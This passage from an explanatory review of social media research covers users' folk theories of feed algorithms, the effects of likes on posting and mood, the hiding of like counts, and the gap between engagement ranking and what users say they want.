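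Awareness also varies with the uses of algorithms a study asks about. Fang and Jin also describe interviews with 30 German internet users, who were well aware of algorithms in advertising, shopping and streaming but knew little about their role in selecting news. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *What Europe Knows and Thinks About Algorithms* (2019) found limited knowledge across Europe, but the algorithms it discusses include those that decide on loans and university places. In *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context*, Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese asked 2,106 people in the Netherlands about false beliefs about algorithms, which people can hold even when they know that algorithms exist.

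The 2025 surveys support only the modest claim that about four in ten people in the UK say they don't understand the systems that fill their feeds, at a time when ranked feeds are everywhere. Nobody measured this share in 2015, so we don't know whether it has fallen since then.

### How people explain their feeds to themselves

People who don't know how the system works usually still have an explanation for what it does. The 2013 interviews show where these folk theories come from. Of the 15 people who knew about the filtering, 12 had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others, and one, with over 900 friends, estimated that only about 30 ever appeared. Seven had reasoned that Facebook must leave things out because there was too much to show. Only three had heard about the filtering from the news or from other people. Those who ran pages applied what they had learned from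 the page statistics to their personal feeds.

Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) recorded ten folk theories among 40 Facebook users, some of them unexpected, in *First I “like” it, then I hide it*. Some people believed that interacting with a friend brings more of that friend's posts, which was broadly right. One ignored certain people to see less of them. Others thought that the feed had a fixed number of places, so unfollowing one person would make room for another, or that a post needed a certain number of likes and comments before Facebook would spread it, so some people commented on their own pictures. Several of these examples also appear in the 2015 paper.

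Some users explained their feed by people's behaviour rather than by software, thinking that a friend missing from it had quit Facebook or didn't care for them. These explanations are the most likely to hurt, and users drop them once they learn that a filter exists.

In *Folk theories of algorithms* (2020), Ytre-Arne and Moe analysed written answers from a representative Norwegian survey in 2019 and found that people saw algorithms in five ways, as confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative. Only "practical" is favourable, and the article's subtitle refers to "digital irritation". These views describe the general character of the system, and a person could hold any of them without knowing whether commenting on a post brings more posts like it or fewer.

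Wrong theories can last for years because users rarely see evidence against them. Eslami and colleagues mention users who blocked new mothers because they believed these women posted too many baby pictures. In fact, baby pictures were common in feeds because they were popular with other users. Blocking the mothers would still have reduced the number of baby pictures, which must have looked like proof. Eslami and colleagues also mention teenagers who added product names to their posts because they thought Facebook favoured commercial words. A teenager who did this and got a few more likes than usual could not tell how many the post would have received without the brand name.

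Chance also makes some mistaken beliefs seem correct. Feeds vary at random and take time to adapt, so a user who tries to influence their feed will often see a change that has another cause, or see no change because the feed has not adapted yet.

People also tend to trust whatever a system gives them. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) reviews experiments in which users rated random outputs as moderately accurate, and in which people were more satisfied with their news feed when they had placebo controls, which did nothing. Users of KnowMe, a system that assessed their personality, thought its assessment more credible than their own account of themselves. Because users may be satisfied even when their theory is wrong and their controls do nothing, satisfaction is not a reliable sign of understanding, including for the satisfied majority in the 2013 follow-up.

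### What people with anxiety, depression or PTSD believe

*Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent account of folk theories, connects them to how people feel. The researchers held seven workshops between March and July 2024 with 21 people who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Each workshop had two to four participants and lasted about two hours. Participants wrote down experiences with their feeds and arranged them on a board by how often they happened and whether they liked the effect on their wellbeing. They then designed a platform that would suit them better. The researchers took notes and looked for patterns across the groups.

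One of the four folk theories they describe, *emotional mismatch*, is that the system doesn't account for how emotionally heavy a post is and shows weddings and breakups alike, however the viewer is feeling. One participant often saw a distressing video about mental health when first opening an app and felt that it affected the whole day. Participants didn't want all such content removed, because the same unpredictability sometimes brought them posts by people whose experiences very closely matched their own.

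*Algorithmic leakage* is the belief that a person's feed can reveal their interests to others. Because people know that recommendations are based on past viewing, someone who opens TikTok near a colleague may show an interest in depression. Some participants thought that information also leaked between services. One of them had searched for symptoms elsewhere and then seen related posts in the feed.

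The other two theories concern exploitation. Under *corporate intentions*, companies know their feeds are addictive and keep them that way for money. Participants who believed this found a platform's reminders to take a break patronizing, although one found similar messages helpful when they came from creators. Under *engagement abuse*, the system uses every interaction to keep people engaged, which harms their wellbeing.

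The theory of engagement abuse is close to right about the mechanism, but it goes too far if it means that every action counts in a post's favour, because X, for one, gives "not interested" a negative weight. The theory of corporate intentions is right that companies tune feeds for time and return visits, but participants also infer a deliberate disregard for their mental health, which a ranking formula can't confirm or refute. Leakage to bystanders is plainly possible, but a single user can't establish whether the search for symptoms caused the later posts.

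### Six ways that action, feed and feeling come apart

Milton and colleagues then asked why these users had trouble connecting what they did with what they saw. They used a model by Don Norman, a writer on design, in which a person has a goal, acts on an object and judges from its response whether the action worked. A door that doesn't show whether to push or pull, for example, fails at the acting stage. The researchers added emotion to this model and called the users' confusion *entanglement*. They divided it into six breakdowns, three in acting on the feed and three in making sense of its response.

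*Hiding* means that users can't find a control for what they want to do, either because it is out of sight or because it doesn't exist. One participant's feed had drifted from science and gardening to anti-vaccine videos, and the participant found no way to reset it. By October 2025, half of Cybersmile's respondents knew of a reset option in an app's settings or had tried one, so the option was effectively hidden from the other half.

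In *guessing*, the user finds several controls and can't tell which one will work. People who wanted less of a certain kind of video tried "not interested" and "do not recommend", and some ended up blocking the creator. One participant was stuck because they wanted only some of the videos from a creator who made both ghost videos and horror.

*Flattening* happens when one control serves several purposes and the platform doesn't distinguish between them. A comment may support, correct or attack a post, but the platform counts it only as a comment. Some participants hesitated to correct a post that stigmatized mental illness because they feared doing so would fill their own feed with similar ones. Viewing time bothered them more. They said platforms could not tell satisfied watching from enraged watching, and one described "reveling in self-hatred" while unable to look away. Their complaint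 fits X's published formula, which treats angry and approving replies alike.

*Dangling* occurs when a user acts and sees no result. Almost every participant said the controls for showing disinterest did not work, and one had blocked the same content "like seven times". These controls may be weak, or they may work too slowly for anyone to notice. Either way, posts that a platform shows to explore a user's tastes would look like failures of the controls.

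*Overloading*, the reverse of flattening, happens when one action sets off several changes at once. One participant liked a single psychology quote and then found their timeline full of inspirational quotes. Another noticed that friends seemed to receive suggestions on mental health after the participant shared something with them, and wished they could share a post without passing on anything else.

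The last is *disempowering*, in which the feed changes without the user causing it or being able to stop it. Participants put autoplay and endless scrolling here. They also described feeds that suddenly went back to generic content, so that months of careful pruning seemed to be lost and distressing posts returned. The TikTok test accounts that followed US politics went through similar lapses, which suggests that these reports are not just faulty memory.

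Several of these categories overlap, and a single bad evening could involve four of them. They are most useful as a list of places where knowledge can fail. Someone who understands exactly how comments affect ranking still can't signal "I disagree, show me less" if the platform has no control for it. Explaining the algorithm to that person would mostly help them understand the problem, not solve it.

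The sample limits how far these findings generalize. The 21 participants averaged 25.5 years old, 17 were white, 13 were women, and all had at least some college education. The paper's abstract describes them as diagnosed, but the researchers also accepted people who had diagnosed themselves, and they did not record who had which condition. They held no workshops with people without mental illness, so they did not test their suggestion that people with mental illness are more attuned to emotional changes in a feed. They also did not examine the participants' feeds. The six breakdowns describe how using a feed feels, and in some cases the feed may have been responding all along.

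### What people do not notice even while choosing

People are conscious of their folk theories, but they may not think at all about how a post's position on the screen influences them. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested this influence. In August 2025, the researchers showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, with ten posts in each. For each of three sets of posts, participants had two minutes to choose between one and three that they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated the order, so that one person saw a given post at the top and another saw it in seventh place, with the same neighbours as far as possible. Any difference in how often people chose posts at different positions would therefore come from the position and not from the posts themselves.

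Posts at the top of the list had about two thirds higher odds of selection than posts in the lower half. Participants chose the top post 628 times and the tenth 426 times. Interest in a post's topic, which participants had declared beforehand, raised the odds of selection by 40 percent. Only interest in the Reddit community that a post came from had a larger effect, roughly doubling the odds.

When the researchers asked afterwards how people had made their choices, 94 percent said that the content of the post had mattered, and 4.6 percent mentioned its position. Participants chose the top posts more often, but position made no detectable difference to how relevant, misleading or well made they thought a post was. Showing the numbers of upvotes and comments in the screenshots made no clear difference either.

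Chan and colleagues call this an implicit bias towards higher-ranked posts. The limit of three choices per screenshot may explain part of it, since participants chose 2.7 posts on average. Anyone who reads from the top and picks whatever looks interesting will often use up their choices before reaching the bottom. They will truthfully say they chose by content, though they never compared the seventh post with the first. Real feeds have no such limit, but people run out of time and patience, so posts at the top probably have an advantage there too. The size of the effect could be quite different on a personalized video feed, where one post fills the screen.

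On a feed that learns from engagement, this advantage can grow. The platform treats clicks on the top post as signs of interest, though some of them result only from the post's position. If the ranking doesn't correct for this, the post stays at the top and collects more clicks. Chan and colleagues compare this to an older experiment on a music site, where showing listeners rankings and download counts made popular songs even more popular, and a song's quality only partly explained its success.

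## How the likes and comments people receive affect their mood

A like is both a signal to the ranking system and a message to the person who posted. Most research on how likes affect people starts from the idea that people compare the likes they get with the likes they expected, and that the gap, which psychologists call a reward prediction error, changes how they feel and how soon they post again. The evidence is much stronger for the effect on posting than for the effect on mood.

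### Likes and the urge to post

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) adapts a theory of how animals behave in a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a lever brings food. Animals press faster when food has been coming at a higher rate, because being slow then means missing more of it. The paper treats posting as pressing the lever and likes as the food.

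In their model, a person decides after each post how long to wait before the next one. Posting takes effort, such as taking and uploading a picture, and the effort weighs most when posts follow each other closely. Waiting means missing likes the person could have been collecting, and they miss more when likes have been plentiful. The model subtracts both the effort and the missed likes from the likes a post received. If the result is positive, the post did better than expected and the person keeps changing their waiting time in the same direction, so someone who had posted a little sooner than before will post sooner still. If it is negative, they reverse direction. They also update their running average of likes, so a count that pleased them last year may be ordinary now. Three numbers describe each user: a starting waiting time, how much effort weighs on them, and a learning rate, which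 sets how strongly each result changes their waiting time.

Lindström and colleagues fitted a learning model to about a million posts by more than 4,000 people on Instagram and on three forums, for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70 percent of Instagram users, it described the timing of posts better than a model without learning. When a person had been getting many likes on Instagram, the gap before their next post was about 18 percent, or roughly eight hours, shorter. On the forums, the gaps were 8, 16 and 18 percent shorter.

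The researchers sorted users into four groups, and the model hardly fit one of them, whose members barely responded to likes. On Instagram, people with many followers also seemed to value each additional like less.

Records of ordinary use can't show whether likes cause people to post more often, because someone on holiday may take better pictures, get more likes and post more often without learning anything from the likes. Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment, in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute online session. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the likes appeared to come from other participants. People waited about 11 percent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. Boredom towards the end can't explain this, because some people started with few likes and others with many.

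Brain imaging results are consistent with the idea that likes work as rewards. Dores, Peixoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Social Feedback Through the “Like” Feature on Brain Activity*, reviewed 11 studies and found that likes activated regions involved in processing rewards, including the nucleus accumbens. The nucleus accumbens also responded more strongly in people who used social media more intensively. But the studies were small, averaging about 46 participants, and none reported calculating how many participants it needed.

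### A rule for mood

Mood may follow the same surprises. Neuroscientists have suggested that it works like a running average of recent prediction errors, and da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, applied this to likes with a simple rule:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m_{\text{old}} + \eta \, (\delta - m_{\text{old}})$$

Here $m$ is mood, with 0 as neutral, and $\delta$ is the surprise, positive when a post gets more likes than expected and negative when it gets fewer. The rate $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far mood moves towards each surprise.

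In an example with invented numbers, a person in a neutral mood has a rate of 0.3. Three posts in a row do badly, each with a surprise of −0.6. By the fourth post, the person expects the lower number, so the surprise is 0.

| Post | Surprise | Calculation | Mood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0 + 0.3 × (−0.6 − 0) | −0.18 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.18 + 0.3 × (−0.6 + 0.18) | −0.31 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.31 + 0.3 × (−0.6 + 0.31) | −0.39 |
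| 4 | 0 | −0.39 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.39) | −0.28 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.28 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.28) | −0.19 |

The fourth post got as few likes as the third, but mood improved because the person no longer expected more. (In practice, expectations would probably adjust a little after every post, but the table changes them all at once to keep the arithmetic short.) Under this rule, people who always get 20 likes and people who always get 2,000 both end up in a neutral mood.

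A successful post can also leave someone in a worse mood for a while. Suppose a post gets more likes than expected, a surprise of +0.6, and mood rises to 0.18. The person now expects somewhat more likes, so the next two posts, which get the usual number, each produce a surprise of −0.2. Mood falls to 0.07 and then to −0.01, slightly below where it started.

Some of these surprises have little to do with what people thought of the post. On a ranked feed, the number of likes depends on how many people the system shows the post to, and the person who posted usually can't see why one post reached fewer people than another. The participant in the 2013 Facebook study who felt "less snubbed" after learning about the filter had, in effect, found a reason to be less surprised by a low count.

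### Cutting people's likes

Da Silva Pinho and colleagues tested whether adolescents are more sensitive to likes than adults. They first fitted the posting model to Instagram records of 16,613 people, about half of them adolescents with estimated ages of 13 to 19 and the rest in their thirties. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44 percent higher than the adults'.

Despite that difference, adolescents and adults overlapped almost completely because learning rates varied so much within each group. The standardized difference was 0.08. If the learning rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would be more sensitive than a randomly chosen adult about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

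The model also measures individuals poorly. When the researchers simulated users with known learning rates and then estimated those rates from the simulated posts, the estimates correlated with the true values at only 0.18. The estimates are accurate enough to compare averages over thousands of people, but not to learn much about any one person. This inaccuracy also weakens the paper's third study, which related the estimated learning rates of 96 young adults to the size of brain regions including the amygdala.

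The Instagram records date from October 2014 to March 2015, before Instagram introduced its ranked feed. A low count then reflected followers' reactions to a post more directly than it does now.

To study mood, the researchers ran an online experiment with 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 aged 30 to 40. Participants scrolled through a feed of memes for 14 minutes and could post their own by choosing one from a set of six. The likes came from 40 people who had rated every meme beforehand. In the first seven minutes, the memes participants could post had 28 to 34 likes each, and in the last seven they had 6 to 18. Participants rated their mood from 1 (extremely negative) to 100 (extremely positive) before the experiment, between the two halves and at the end.

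| Average change in mood, in points | Aged 16–20 | Aged 30–40 |
|---|---|---|
| During the half with many likes | +0.70 | +3.89 |
| During the half with few likes | −5.96 | −2.71 |
| Over the whole experiment | −5.26 | +1.19 |

When their likes fell, the adolescents' mood dropped about six points and the adults' dropped about three. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but small. If we compare every adolescent with every adult, the adolescent's mood dropped further in about 59 percent of the pairs. Participants' reported social anxiety and problematic social media use did not account for the effect.

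The cut in likes did not slow people's posting, regardless of age, although adolescents posted less often throughout. This fits poorly with the reward-learning account, which uses one mechanism to explain both posting and mood, and it doesn't match the 11 percent difference that Lindström and colleagues found. Seven minutes may have been too short for people to change their habits, as many posted fewer than ten times in the whole session.

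The drop in mood is hard to attribute to fewer likes, because every participant had the half with many likes first. Fourteen minutes of memes might make people a little bored or irritable anyway, and teenagers might get bored sooner. The researchers had no group whose likes stayed the same, so they can't separate this effect from that of fewer likes. They also lowered the number of likes in the second half by offering memes that fewer people had liked, which were presumably less funny.

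In other ways the experiment may understate the effect. A stranger's like on a joke somebody else wrote reflects little judgment of the person who posted it. People probably care more about how classmates respond to a picture of their face. Dores and colleagues report that feedback from a person participants viewed more positively led to more activity in two of the brain regions that respond to rewards.

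The experiment doesn't test the mood rule itself, either. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues had only three mood ratings per person and few posts, so they could not follow mood from one post to the next. They used the rule only in simulations, which predicted larger mood swings for adolescents. They suggest that small effects could matter because young people get so much feedback. But the rule predicts that mood recovers once expectations adjust, so repeated disappointments wouldn't simply add up. Instead, it predicts a less stable mood. The researchers point out that highly variable mood in adolescence predicts later mood disorders, but they did not measure variability in this experiment.

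### Instagram's test of hidden counts

If likes affect mood through the number shown, removing the number might help. Another reason to try removing it is that counts make it easy to compare oneself with others. In a large international study, Facebook (2020) found that people who saw proportionally more posts with many likes or comments reported more social comparison, although this doesn't show that the counts were the cause.

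Instagram announced in April 2019 that it would test hiding the number of likes on a post from everyone except the person who posted it. The test, known internally as Project Daisy, reached the United States that November. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the aim was to "depressurize" the app, especially for young people.

Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quotes a slide that employees showed Mark Zuckerberg in 2020: "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures." Yet teenagers had told the company in focus groups that like counts made them anxious.

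*Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center based on the same leak, gives a more favourable account. Likes mattered less to people whose feeds hid the counts, and teenagers reported benefits for themselves and others. One person in the test was glad that "I'll be the only one that will notice if it flopped". Hiding the counts made little difference to older Facebook users, who had already worried little about likes.

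The two accounts are compatible, since hiding counts seems to have reduced people's worry about others seeing a low number without measurably changing how they felt overall. The discussion paper counts the teenagers' reports as positive effects on wellbeing, but people may say a change helped because they know it was meant to reduce pressure. The company's broader measures are less prone to this problem, though they may not be sensitive enough to detect a modest benefit to the minority who care most about likes.

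The reward-learning account would not predict much of an effect from Daisy anyway, because users could still see their own like counts and be just as disappointed by a post as before. The test hid those counts from other people and made it harder for users to compare themselves with others, so its result is little evidence of what would happen if people stopped seeing their own likes.

Hiding like counts had drawbacks. Some users missed them as a guide to what was worth reading, and one said they might look properly at a meme with a hundred thousand likes but not at others. Instagram's revenue fell by about 1 percent in the test, with a margin of error nearly as large. The internal research team thought the findings did not strongly support a launch and described the decision as a judgment call.

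In May 2021 the company gave users the option to hide like counts, which was off by default. According to Wells and colleagues, executives had argued that launching it would make the company look as though it cared. Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts* reports that Mosseri told reporters hiding likes had changed how people felt much less than the company expected, but that it was "pretty polarizing". If some people felt better and others worse, an average effect close to zero would hide both changes.

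### Grosser's objections

The artist Ben Grosser has been hiding social media counts since 2012, when he released Facebook Demetricator, a browser extension that removes every number from Facebook's pages. Versions for Twitter and Instagram followed. In *Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, Grosser argues that Instagram set up its test of hiding likes in a way that was likely to find nothing.

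Two of his objections are strong. People could still see their own likes, and Instagram still showed other numbers, including comment, view and follower counts, so users could still compare themselves with others. A 17-year-old in California told Wells and colleagues that looking at her follower count was usually a "kick in the gut", and Daisy would not have hidden that count.

His other objections concern the option that Instagram released in 2021. Turning off other people's counts took six taps through the menus, and hiding the count on one's own posts took three more taps for every new post. Even then, notifications showed the likes. These are good reasons to expect that few people would use the option and that it would do little for those who did. But they don't explain the results of the earlier test, in which the company hid the counts itself.

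Grosser reports that users of his extensions say they feel less anxious, less competitive and less compulsive. But these people went looking for a tool to hide the numbers, so they were probably more bothered by them than most, and he had no comparison group. Instagram, which profits from engagement, and Grosser, who has spent a decade arguing against visible metrics, both have a stake in whether hiding the numbers helps.

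### A three-week trial

*The Uneven Benefits of Hiding Social Cues* (2026), an independent trial, avoids some of these problems. It randomly assigned 140 people to one of two versions of a custom app called Smolgram, where they viewed photos, reels and stories for three weeks. One version showed the usual metrics and the other hid them. Participants were about 22 years old on average, and roughly two thirds were women.

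Hiding the metrics had no clear average effect on positive feelings, on the balance of positive and negative feelings, or on flourishing, a broad measure of how well people think their lives are going. The same was true among the 72 people who had used the app on at least 14 days. The estimates all suggested a slight benefit, and with 123 people in the analysis, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

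People who did not see metrics did report slightly more social support, but the evidence is weak. The result was only just significant (p = 0.046) and faded when the researchers used a different method to adjust for a difference in follower counts between the groups. The trial also tested six outcomes, and if they were independent, at least one would reach this level by chance about a quarter of the time.

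The group without metrics also viewed fewer photos in the app (an average of 49, compared with 88 in the other group) and gave fewer likes (61, compared with 102). It was lower on all seven types of activity that the researchers counted, though only the difference in photo views was statistically significant on its own. The researchers treat the consistent direction as further evidence, but someone who opens the app less will have lower numbers on all seven, so this is much weaker evidence than seven separate results would be.

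The "uneven" in the title refers to neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel negative emotions. Participants rated how neurotic they were on Instagram. Neuroticism changed the effect of hiding metrics on all three measures of wellbeing, but the trial's supplementary document is inconsistent about the direction. According to its text, more neurotic participants benefited more, but its table of results indicates the opposite. The researchers coded seeing metrics as 1 and not seeing them as 0, so a negative number means that hiding metrics helped. For positive feelings, the table has −0.31 for people low in neuroticism, −0.07 for people in the middle and +0.18 for people high in it. On this reading, hiding metrics helped the least neurotic participants and may have slightly harmed the most neurotic.

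A coding mistake could explain the discrepancy, but the figures for people in the middle match the trial's main results, which use the same coding. Separately, the document mentions the Instagram version of the personality questionnaire only in connection with the final survey. If the neuroticism scores came from that survey, three weeks with or without metrics could already have affected them. The trial is therefore weak support for either view, including the intuitive one that anxious people would benefit most from hidden counts.

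### Kind and hostile comments

Researchers know much less about comments than about likes. Likes are easy to count and all mean roughly the same thing, while a comment can be praise, a correction, a joke or abuse. The models above include only likes, and da Silva Pinho and colleagues name comments as the next thing to study. They suggest using software to judge the tone of each comment, since earlier research has found that more emotional messages affect people more.

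Lindström and colleagues mention two earlier studies. In one, people who received more replies on a discussion forum went on to spend more time there, as a reward model would predict. In the other, people whose posts drew negative evaluations wrote worse posts afterwards, although learning theory would predict that they'd improve. Negative feedback apparently doesn't simply have the opposite effect of a like.

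In the review by Dores and colleagues, negative feedback such as a hostile comment or a dislike mainly activated two areas at the front of the brain, but the evidence was much less extensive than for likes, and the reviewers call for more research. Brain activity also doesn't show how bad a comment made somebody feel or for how long.

The mood rule can at least show why hostile comments might affect mood more than missing likes. If likes are the only feedback, the worst a post can do is get none. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person expects feedback worth 0.5 from a post. Getting no likes is worth 0, so the surprise is −0.5, and at a rate of 0.3 a neutral mood falls to −0.15. If the post draws abuse worth −1, the surprise is −1.5 and mood falls to −0.45. A model that only counted responses would predict a good mood if the abusive comments brought the total far above usual.

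The same rule implies that people who receive abuse under every post will come to expect it and return to a neutral mood. That is hard to believe, which suggests that an explanation based on likes can't account for hostility just by counting it as a negative number.

Hiding like counts does not address hostile comments. If a feed ranks posts higher for getting replies, including angry ones, angry replies can cause it to show a post to more strangers, which can bring more angry replies.

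## How feeds ranked by engagement affect wellbeing

People who never post receive no likes, but their feeds can still affect their mood. Their feeds show them more of the kinds of posts they like, comment on and watch, and seeing those posts changes how they feel. If people engaged mainly with posts that did them good, a feed ranked by engagement would do them good too. The effect therefore depends on how well engagement reflects what people want.

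Economists distinguish what people say they want (stated preferences) from what their behaviour suggests they want (revealed preferences). Engagement-based feeds rely on revealed preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of potato chips to explain how this can go wrong. A party guest eats nearly all the chips, so the host concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl. But the guest may be hoping that the host will move the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

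### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The two share one account, and the platform sees only what the account does. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and the researchers treat its preferences as the person's real ones. Once the app is open, any post that appeals to the impulsive self makes the person go straight on to the next one. The reflective self can close the app only after a post that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

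The outcome depends on four numbers. The chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self is $p$, which the paper calls "moreishness". The chance that the reflective self is still interested after each post is $q$. While that interest lasts, a post is worth $\bar v$ to the reflective self on average. $W$ is the value of spending the time each post takes on something else, such as sleep.

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the person gains $\bar v - W$ per post, and this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ posts on average. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the person keeps scrolling until a post fails to tempt the impulsive self. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ posts on average, and each one costs $W$ and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives

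$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{benefit} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

In an example with invented numbers, a post is worth 1.5 and the time it takes is worth 1. The platform tries out several kinds of posts.

| Kind of posts | $p$ | $q$ | Average session | Benefit per visit |
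|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 posts | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.90 | 11 posts | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 posts | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.9 | 0.90 | None, as the user stays away | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 posts | 7 |

Very moreish posts and posts that stay interesting for longer both raise the average session from 10 posts to 14. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart, although the user benefits seven times as much from the posts that stay interesting. If the platform keeps making its posts more moreish, sessions lengthen to 15 posts, at which point the user gets no benefit. Making the posts any more moreish causes the user to quit. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the most engaged users.

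In this model, tempting posts can be good for the user, because a post that appeals to the impulsive self may also be worth more to the reflective one. Suppose that in the example a post's value rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 rise in $p$. Pursuing engagement then helps the user up to $p = 0.5$, where a session averages 11 posts and is worth 6 to them. Beyond that, sessions get longer but are worth less, until at about $p = 0.9$ session length peaks at an average of almost 19 posts and a session is worth nothing.

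The platform in the model wants its users to be happy, so the harm comes entirely from misreading their behaviour. A well-meaning outsider whose browser plug-in reranked posts by a user's past activity would make the same mistake. Companies that sell users' attention to advertisers have less reason to correct it.

The paper has no data on real users, and the model makes some strong assumptions. One is that the reflective self can correctly estimate what a visit is worth. Nobody in the model keeps using an app that leaves them worse off on average, but real people who overestimate the benefit might.

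### What people say they want to see

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied whether engagement and stated preferences differ among 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked participants how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

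The table gives the difference between the ranked and time-ordered tweets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers vary.

| Ranked tweets compared with time-ordered tweets | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the tweet expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets also made readers feel slightly more sadness (+0.09), anxiety (+0.12) and happiness (+0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether a ranking keeps users coming back, but it increased every emotion they measured.

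Overall, participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the time-ordered ones. Their stated preferences differed from their engagement on political tweets, which they wanted less when the ranking had chosen them. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

The researchers then simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. These tweets made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the ones Twitter had ranked highest. Some of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because people rated their feelings and their wish to see each tweet in one sitting, and someone who has just said that a tweet made them sad is unlikely to ask for more like it. The simulated feed also contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents than Twitter's did, but about as much hostility towards those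 opponents.

Participants had to respond to all the tweets, including ones they might have scrolled past. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study measured reactions to single tweets, so it can't show how people felt after a month of reading such a feed.

The study of 715 X users that Stanford HAI described suggests that replies mislead the ranking about people's values. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) scored how well posts matched people's own values, from −1 for perfect opposition to 1 for perfect agreement. Posts from accounts people followed scored 0.30, while posts the ranking promoted scored −0.15. Posts that people liked matched their values fairly well (0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans), as did posts they reposted (0.41 and 0.28),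 but posts they replied to hardly matched at all (−0.07 and 0.06).

This supports the researchers' view that angry replies distort the ranking, but the figures come from only 961 actions by 149 participants, and only 6.8 percent of those actions, about 65, were replies. The mismatch with what the ranking promoted was also much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study Republicans had a slightly positive match. A general flaw in ranking by engagement should affect both parties, so some of the mismatch may come from the mix of people and posts on X.

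### Feeds that young adults put together themselves

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, looked for the same gap in how young Americans deal with news. In a survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and respond to them as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but didn't engage with them any more.

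The researchers then interviewed 20 participants aged 19 to 24. Each one chose a fictional user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and built an ideal news feed for that person from 15 posts. Participants then saw the same posts ranked by total engagement. They described their own feeds as more satisfying than the engagement-ranked ones, and their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top. Their rankings resembled the engagement ranking less than a random order did.

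Participants' feeds contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking, unlike the feed Milli and colleagues simulated from stated preferences. One reason may be that people choose differently for a fictional stranger than for themselves. Kim and colleagues used fictional users so that participants wouldn't feel judged on their own habits, but the resulting feeds reflect what young people think a good feed should contain, not necessarily what they would enjoy reading.

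The study can't show how common the gap is, since the researchers interviewed only people who had shown one in the survey. Only four of the 38 people who reached that stage had not shown a gap. The comparison feed ranked posts by everyone's engagement and wasn't personalized, so it was probably worse than the feeds participants see on their phones.

### Reranking the feed for ten days and for six months

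Asking people about individual posts can't show what happens when their feed changes and they keep using it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran the ten-day experiment on X that reduced anger and sadness, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about 11 percent of participants' feeds. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved such posts far down the feed for some people and added extra ones for others, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

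The extension also placed short surveys in the feed. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness than their comparison group, while people who saw more of them reported more of both, by about the same amounts. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. After the experiment, the researchers asked participants how often they had felt these emotions while using social media over the past week, and found no significant differences.

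The surveys appeared just after where the extension had removed or added a post, so they measured reactions within moments of reading. This may explain why adding about 11 posts a day, which raised exposure by 23 percent, changed people's feelings as much as cutting exposure by 91 percent. The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts make people angry and sad as they read, but it provides no evidence that seeing fewer of them for a week changes how people feel after they close the app.

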